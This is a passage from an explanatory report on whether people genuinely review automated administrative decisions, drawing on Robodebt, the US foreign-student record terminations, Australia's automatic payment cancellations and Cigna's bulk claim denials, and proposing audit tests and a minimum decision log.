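| Sampled batch | "I released these 9,000 grants after reviewers read a random sample of 440 and found nine errors, within the limit of ten, and nobody read the other files." |
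| Rule-level approval | "I approved the rules that decided this claim after lawyers checked them and staff tested them, and no person considered the claim itself." |

Agencies will be tempted to leave out the last part of the statements for batches and rules. They can also state whether a reviewer read a particular applicant's file as part of the sample.

The wrong statement can mislead an appeal body about what it is reviewing. Suppose Mr Diaz claims a $300 grant and attaches a medical letter that would entitle him to a further $200, which he does not know to ask for. The system ignores the letter and grants $300, and his file is not in the sample. The agency then writes to him that "an officer considered your claim and supporting documents".

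If Mr Diaz appeals, the appeal body will reasonably assume that an officer read the medical letter and found it insufficient. It may defer to that judgment, or look for flaws in reasoning that never took place. If the agency had told the truth, the appeal body would know that nobody had weighed the letter. It could then consider the letter afresh and ask whether the system had also ignored other people's medical letters.

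An agency can also mislead an appeal body by describing a person's decision as automatic. If an official overrides the system's recommendation to grant a claim, but the agency writes only that the claim was decided automatically under approved rules, the appeal body may examine the rules, find nothing wrong with them, and never learn that the official's judgment was the problem.

### The moral crumple zone

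Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when such a system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Here, blaming the person protects the technology and the organisation behind it from much of the criticism. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators took much of the blame, although a control-room light had led them to believe that a stuck-open valve was closed.

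Green, who surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, argues that such policies create the same problem in public agencies. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Representatives of the three companies behind the technology blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had chosen to use a system that he admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

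Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, so some of the blame was fair. Elish's idea is most useful for asking what the person could have done differently. A reviewer who had 20 minutes for a file and never opened it deserves criticism, but if the reviewer had 2.88 minutes and a target to meet, most of the criticism should go to whoever set the target.

### What Robodebt removed

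Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful test of these ideas because the government removed most of the human checking and investigators later examined who had approved the change. Before the scheme, the Department of Human Services compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Officers investigated roughly 20,000 of the riskiest, according to acting Commonwealth Ombudsman Richard Glenn's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details. The department planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17.

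*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) includes an overview of the new process by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. Officers no longer asked employers for the facts. Instead, the department wrote to recipients and asked them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not, the system spread the income their employer had reported evenly over a period, often the whole year, and raised a debt if the average was too high for the benefit they had received.

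The law, however, based the benefit on what a person actually earned each fortnight. Someone who earned $1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 16, would have an annual income of $13,000, or an average of $500 a fortnight. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the system would calculate a $200 overpayment for each of the 16 fortnights. It would bill them $3,200 even though they had correctly reported no income for that period.

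In the department's 2015 trials, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so officials could expect the system to use averages for most people. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had processed.

A person applying Robodebt's method would have produced the same debts as the online system. From July 2015, before that system began, staff manually applied the approach that the department was planning to automate, and according to Glenn, they investigated 100,000 discrepancies this way. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun's summary of the Royal Commission's main message, that there "should have been a human in the loop". Staff in that role would have prevented the harm only if they had also kept the duty to find out what people earned and the power to drop a debt that the evidence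 did not support.

### Who the government held responsible

While the scheme was running, the government placed much of the responsibility on recipients. In 2018 the department told the Ombudsman that it used averages only when people had not taken the opportunity to provide information. Some of these people had never received the letter. Others could not find payslips from up to five years earlier, which the department's website had advised people to keep for only six months. Elish's idea is about people who operate a system, but it fits these recipients well because they took the blame for a calculation the department did not explain to them.

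Ministers also relied on the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Glenn had found the debts "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS" (the department). That could be true of the $3,200 debt in the example if the department had only the annual total. He had also concluded that the system's rules reflected the legislation. But the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had legal advice from 2014 that raised doubts about averaging, and its officials had given him a false explanation of why that advice no longer applied.

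Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won because averages alone could not prove a debt. The Department of Human Services followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but continued to use averages for everyone else, and nobody took responsibility for correcting the system. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, which made them easier to ignore.

In September 2019 the government's chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, concluded that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government stopped relying solely on averages that November. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. In July 2023 the Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

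### How the scheme won approval

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The investigators cleared three former officials and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later became prime minister. They found that the other two, both former officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled the Department of Social Services by telling its staff that the scheme would not use averaging, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. The investigators did not refer either for prosecution because they did not have enough admissible evidence.

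As the report describes it, the 2015 approval of Robodebt resembled signing off a list. Robodebt was one of 51 budget proposals from Mr Morrison's portfolio. A committee of senior ministers considered these and many others over several weeks. The ministers mostly read summaries and paid little attention to the attached documents. The Robodebt proposal did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. The head of Mr Morrison's department had signed it, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission held that ministers were entitled to rely on such signatures.

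That conclusion is fair to a minister with 51 proposals to consider, but it allows one official's false assurance to pass through several approvals without anyone checking it. The investigators thought that competent, independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the scheme in that form. An agency therefore has reason to attach the lawyer's written advice to the approval of a system, so that the senior official does not sign relying only on a colleague's assurance.

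Senior officials eventually faced some consequences. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 people had breached the code of conduct 97 times. Two former agency heads were responsible for 25 of the breaches, according to ACOSS, the national body for community services. But both had left the public service, so the commissioner in charge could not impose sanctions on them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended changing the law so that former agency heads could face disciplinary findings.

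By February 2026, the government had implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations that ministers receive any legal advice on whether a budget proposal needs new legislation, and that agency heads have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations. In March, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) told officials preparing legislation that a system needs express legal authority to make administrative decisions.

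The Royal Commission also recommended that the government consider a general legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government consulted the public on the framework between November 2024 and January 2025. In July 2026 it was still planning to develop one, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

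### Justifying the system before anyone reviews a case

Green argues that governments use the promise of human oversight to make flawed systems seem acceptable. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" that staff would review. Similarly, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case before it because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if the score does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

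Green's alternative for high-stakes decisions has two stages. In the first, an agency must justify the system and its oversight in a written report. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision requires and how reliable the algorithm is. Green would let the algorithm make most decisions alone where discretion matters little and it has passed rigorous tests. If the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it must show by experiment that they can, testing members of the public first and then the staff who will do the work. It must also monitor the results after the system goes into use.

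The agency must then publish the report and obtain democratic approval. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval to use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests letting the public comment on a proposal and requiring the agency to respond.

Robodebt supports the first stage of this plan, because anyone seriously trying to justify averaging would have had to explain why an annual total showed what someone earned in a particular fortnight. It also shows how the second stage could fail, since elected ministers approved the scheme without knowing how it worked. Publishing the method might have helped, because community services could then have explained the problem with averages before the first debt notice. The department began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016, and by December these services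 were explaining the problem to the minister.

However, people would still need someone with power over their own case, because a council's approval of an accurate system would not correct the system's mistaken refusals. Green himself cites Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics and context.

According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), an algorithm made the final decision on older Australians' aged care funding for most of a year, and nobody could override a wrong result. After complaints and pressure from the Senate, the government allowed overrides, but only in "clearly incorrect" cases. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes a system in which even a tribunal could only order another assessment, after which the system would decide again. Such an appeal is little help to someone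 whose circumstances the system cannot take into account.

Green does not propose abolishing human oversight, so he could accept this point. His evidence that people often override systems badly applies less to an appeal, because the applicant can supply facts the system never had. The agency should therefore give someone the power to correct each case, but not use that power to justify adopting the system. If the system is too unreliable to use without reviewers, the agency needs evidence that reviewers catch its errors.

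Ms Chaney's bill, which she introduced in September 2026, would require human oversight and the power to override high-risk decisions across the federal government, along with a right to fast review. An article on her website, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because the government is developing its own safeguards.

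## Checking from the records whether review took place

An auditor, ombudsman or lawyer usually investigates long after the decision, when the official may have forgotten the case or changed jobs. To find out whether anyone considered it, they have to rely on time stamps, document logs, written reasons, and figures on overrides and appeals. Any of these can mislead, so they should compare several. They should also assess separately whether the decision was correct, because a reviewer can confirm a correct refusal without reading the file, or read every page and still get it wrong.

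### Time spent and documents opened

A very short review time is strong evidence that nobody read the file, and Indian and Australian courts have used it that way. If the shortest files at an agency take three minutes to read, a reviewer who closed one after 40 seconds almost certainly did not read it. A long time proves much less, because a file can stay open while the reviewer is at lunch. The time stamp may also record when a case was released rather than when it was reviewed. Under joint release, a reviewer might study 50 cases during the morning and release them all in the same second.

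Auditors should ask for the time spent on each case, since an average can hide unread files. A reviewer who averages 20 minutes over 250 refusals may have spent 33 minutes on 150 of them and a few seconds on the other 100. Comparing times with file lengths also helps. Someone who reads the documents will usually need longer for 60 pages than for six, so if both files take the same time, the reviewer may be looking only at the summary.

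A log of opened documents is most useful for showing which documents nobody opened. If Ms Novak's claim depended on her payslip and nobody opened the payslip before refusing her, nobody checked it, unless the screen displayed it in some other way. A logged opening doesn't prove that anyone read the document, because some software opens every attachment automatically, and a reviewer who knows about the log can click through them all. The log can also make a careful reviewer look careless if they read the documents in a second system that the auditor has not examined.

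### Repeated wording

Careful reviewers also use templates, so an auditor who finds identical reasons should check whether each reason would also be true of other applicants. "Income exceeds limit" would fit hundreds of files, while a sentence about $900 of overtime in March would fit very few. The auditor could then take 50 refusals that share a sentence and compare it with the documents in each file. If the sentence is false in several of them, the reviewers probably used the template without reading the documents.

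If a language model drafts the reasons, the auditor needs the model's draft as well as the final text. If reviewers left 990 of 1,000 drafts unchanged, the details in those 990 show what the software extracted from the files, not what the reviewers considered.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Suppose the invented agency's reviewers override 1% of the 1,000 refusals that the system recommends each month. As at the Polish job centres, the override rate gives only the maximum number of errors they could have corrected, here ten a month.

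| Wrong refusals among the 1,000 | Most that ten overrides could have corrected |
|---|---|
| 10 | All of them |
| 40 | A quarter |
| 120 | 8% |

The agency's true figure is 120, so at least 110 people are still wrongly refused. An auditor who knew only the override rate could not tell this agency from one with an excellent system and perfect reviewers.

A high override rate can be just as misleading. If reviewers overrode 120 refusals chosen at random, they would correct about 14 errors and reverse about 106 correct decisions.

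The auditor can estimate the number of errors by asking experienced staff to reread a random sample of final refusals. These staff should not see the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's conclusion because, as the AEPD warns, the people who supervise reviewers may defer to the system too. If the ten overrides were all correct, 990 refusals remain, of which 110 are wrong, and a sample of 200 would contain about 22 of them. The 95% range would then be 7% to 16%, or roughly 73 to 159 wrong refusals. Even at the bottom of that range, the reviewers caught no more than 12% of the errors.

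### Why appeals undercount errors

Successful appeals reveal some mistakes that reviewers missed, but many people never appeal a wrong decision, and some decisions can't be appealed. If 30 of the 990 people refused by the invented agency appealed and 15 won, the agency could report that appeals had overturned only 1.5% of its refusals, even though 11% were wrong. A critic could report that half of the appeals succeeded, which would overstate the error rate because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

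A decision may be reversed on appeal even though the reviewer overlooked nothing, because the applicant supplied a new document or explained their circumstances for the first time. The auditor should find out whether the fact that decided the appeal was already in the file. If it was, the auditor can check whether the reviewer opened the document that contained it.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

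The agency can measure directly how often reviewers notice mistakes by seeding errors. It can copy a closed case with a known answer, change the name, and alter the recommendation so that it conflicts with the payslip. It then places the case in the ordinary queue and makes sure no letter or payment goes out. Fifty such cases at 20 minutes each would take about 17 of the reviewers' 480 hours a month. The ICO suggests a similar test it calls "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

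If the reviewers catch 20 of the 50, their catch rate is 40%, with a 95% range of about 28% to 54%. If they caught real mistakes at that rate, they would correct between 33 and 65 of the 120 wrong refusals each month, but they override only ten refusals. Most likely, the planted mistakes were easier to notice than the real ones, or the reviewers recognised the tests. An agency that published only the 40% figure would therefore overstate how well its reviewers catch real mistakes.

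The test can also raise the detection rate it is meant to measure, because people tend to find more errors when errors are common. Adding 50 errors raises the share of wrong refusals in the queue from 12% to 16%. Using fewer seeded errors, spread over several months, would disturb the queue less. The agency should also plant cases in which the recommendation looks odd but is right, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

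### The American students' records

An auditor could apply these tests to the foreign students' records that US immigration officials terminated in 2025 after a bulk search of a crime database. The records were in SEVIS, the system schools use to report whether foreign students are meeting their visa conditions. Fifteen minutes after the State Department replied, the division chief sent an order about 735 students that read "Please terminate all in SEVIS", according to Mshale's *The US government has a new policy* (2025).

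According to the hearing transcript from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Andre Watson, the official who testified, described the earlier stages as "a case-by-case review" by 10 to 20 federal employees. He estimated that the search took them two to three weeks, with help from contractors. If they had spent all that time on the roughly 16,000 initial matches, working 40 hours a week, they would have had three to nine minutes for each. An auditor who looked only at staff hours might have found his description plausible.

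The government's lawyer explained that, for quality control, staff checked that the student and the person in the crime database were the same, and found 23 false matches. If all 23 were among the roughly 6,400 names sent to the State Department, the error rate was under 0.4%. But that figure counts only mistaken identity, and doesn't measure whether correctly identified students should have lost their records.

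The staff had also sorted the matches by charge and outcome, but the list still included the plaintiff, Akshar Patel, whose record included the words "case dismissed". The State Department returned all the names, and Watson did not know how it had analysed them. Nobody had put the initiative in writing, so there were no written instructions to compare with what the staff did.

The reason entered in Mr Patel's record was also wrong. Someone had chosen a menu option that included "failure to maintain status", although the government's lawyer told the judge that Mr Patel had been in the country lawfully throughout. The lawyer conceded that the option was "not necessarily the right one". He did not know whether a contractor or a junior employee had chosen it, and guessed that they did so because they needed a text box for the database match.

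By the hearing, there were about 60 lawsuits with hundreds of plaintiffs, but the terminations had affected thousands of students, so counting only those who sued would have missed most of the students affected. On 25 April, after judges had ruled against the government in dozens of cases, the Justice Department said that immigration officials would restore the records, at least temporarily (WYSU, 2025). According to the AIP, Watson left the department that summer, which illustrates the risk of relying on an official's memory instead of a log.

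### Australia's automatic cancellations

Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, officials spoke to people and often changed the result, but still did not make one of the decisions the law required. The framework penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. Outsourced employment services record most of the failures. After repeated failures, an officer at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, asks whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer is not satisfied and records a third failure in the final penalty stage, the computer system cancels the payment, and the person loses at least four weeks' income.

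Until April 2022, the law required the agency to cancel or reduce the payment in these circumstances. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the officer also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate, for instance when someone had missed a morning appointment but attended later that day. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that nobody had changed the system or the officers' procedures. Officers recorded the failure, and the system cancelled the payment before anyone considered whether to impose a penalty. The agencies unlawfully cancelled payments to 964 people in this way before the programme's department, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), paused such cancellations in July 2024.

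Officers never went on to consider whether a penalty was appropriate, but most of the usual signs of review would have reassured an auditor. Officers had to interview the jobseeker, record an explanation and note the evidence for it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that they investigated 18,170 reported failures between April 2022 and July 2024 and rejected 27% of them, or about 4,900. That rate suggests that officers listened to people's excuses, but an auditor could not tell from it whether they had considered the penalty.

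The agencies' own quality checks also missed the problem. Services Australia checked for decisions that legislation did not support, but it assumed the automation was lawful. At DEWR, the policy staff thought the lawyers knew how the system worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the amendment. Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising on something else, and DEWR took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations. An auditor could have found the error sooner by listing each question the decision-maker had to answer under the statute and checking that each had a recorded answer.

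Appeals were unlikely to expose the error. The template cancellation letter gave no detailed reasons and mentioned the right to a review in small print. Jobseekers could not appeal against the assessment that moved them into the final penalty stage, although Services Australia found that 51% of the people it assessed in one three-month period could not meet their requirements. DEWR could not tell the Ombudsman how many of the employment services' decisions jobseekers had challenged. The investigators also watched four recorded interviews about failures. In one, the officer imposed a penalty without offering a review, which a written note might not have shown.

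The agencies' data also showed that First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments the system unlawfully cancelled, but on average only 16% of the people using the employment service. A difference that large was a good reason to examine some of the cases, though it does not prove that officers failed to review them.

By 1 December 2025, the government had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,964. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports that the government also promised A$44 million, largely for "human decision-makers". More staff will help only if the new process requires them to decide whether to impose the penalty, since an officer had already handled each of the unlawful cancellations. DEWR resumed two other parts of the framework on 26 October 2026. People Matters (2026) reports that penalties for persistent failures, the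 kind the Ombudsman found unlawful, are expected to stay paused until the first quarter of 2027.

### Cigna's bulk denials

A lawsuit against the American health insurer Cigna raises similar questions about a private company. Cigna's PxDx process compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna's coverage policy does not accept that diagnosis for the procedure, the claim goes to a company doctor for sign-off. Patients allege that the doctors rejected claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, the same pace as in the order about the 735 students.

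Cigna disputes that figure. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which contains both sides' accounts, Cigna says that doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information". It also argues that PxDx identified claims that it had a right to deny. That argument would be a good answer to a complaint that the denials were wrong, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that no doctor considered the claims, because the policy may not cover a claim even if no doctor read it. A doctor may need very little time if a code and a coverage rule settle the matter, but the patients say that Cigna promised them a doctor's judgment.

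The court has not decided who is right. In March 2025 it dismissed the patients' claim for benefits under their health plans, along with three of the six plaintiffs. It allowed claims to proceed that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, so two remained (*Joint Stipulation* (2026)). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed written arguments from October 2026 to March 2027 on whether the plaintiffs may represent other patients. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

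### The minimum log

An outsider should not need two million pages to find out whether someone considered a claim. For each case, the agency could keep the following:

| Record | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The system's version, recommendation and any summary | What the reviewer had to check, and which other cases may share a fault |
| Documents opened, by whom and when | Whether anyone opened the deciding document before the decision |
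| The reviewer's view before seeing the recommendation | Whether they formed one of their own |
| An answer to each question that the law leaves to a person | Whether anyone exercised the discretion |
| The final reason, and any draft by software | Whether the reason fits the file, and who wrote it |
| Who signed, when, and for how many cases | Whether the signature covered one case or a batch |
| Later corrections and appeals, with the reason for each | Which errors the reviewer could have caught |

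If nobody read an application before it was granted, the entries about documents and the reviewer's view should show that. The agency also needs to keep the results of its seeded errors and random samples, because a single case can't show how many mistakes reviewers miss. Reviewers and managers should not be able to edit an entry without leaving a trace. The agency has to keep the log for at least as long as the applicant can challenge the decision.

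Such a log creates privacy risks for applicants because it could duplicate medical letters or reveal to more staff that someone has fled a violent partner. Deleting the log every day, as Canadian immigration officers do with Chinook's spreadsheets, would remove evidence that an applicant may need. The agency can reduce the risk by storing a reference to each document instead of a copy, as long as it preserves the version the reviewer saw.

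Staff also have reason to object, because managers could turn the time stamps into speed targets or discipline someone for pausing over a distressing file. Reviewers might respond by opening documents they don't need and leaving them on the screen, which would make the log less reliable. The agency can limit these effects by recording only what happens to a case, and not keystrokes, breaks or webcam images. It should also avoid ranking individual reviewers by how many seeded errors they catch. With 50 seeded errors split among four reviewers, each would see about 12, and someone who caught five of 12 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 19% to 68%.

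Replacing names with numbers would offer little protection in a team of four, where a manager can easily guess who handled which case. The agency also cannot make reviewers completely anonymous, because the ICO expects organisations to be able to review decisions again if there is "one rogue human reviewer", which requires knowing which decisions that person made. The agency could instead let managers see only team totals and give the detailed log to an internal auditor, who would open a reviewer's entries when an applicant challenges a decision or a problem is found in a sample.
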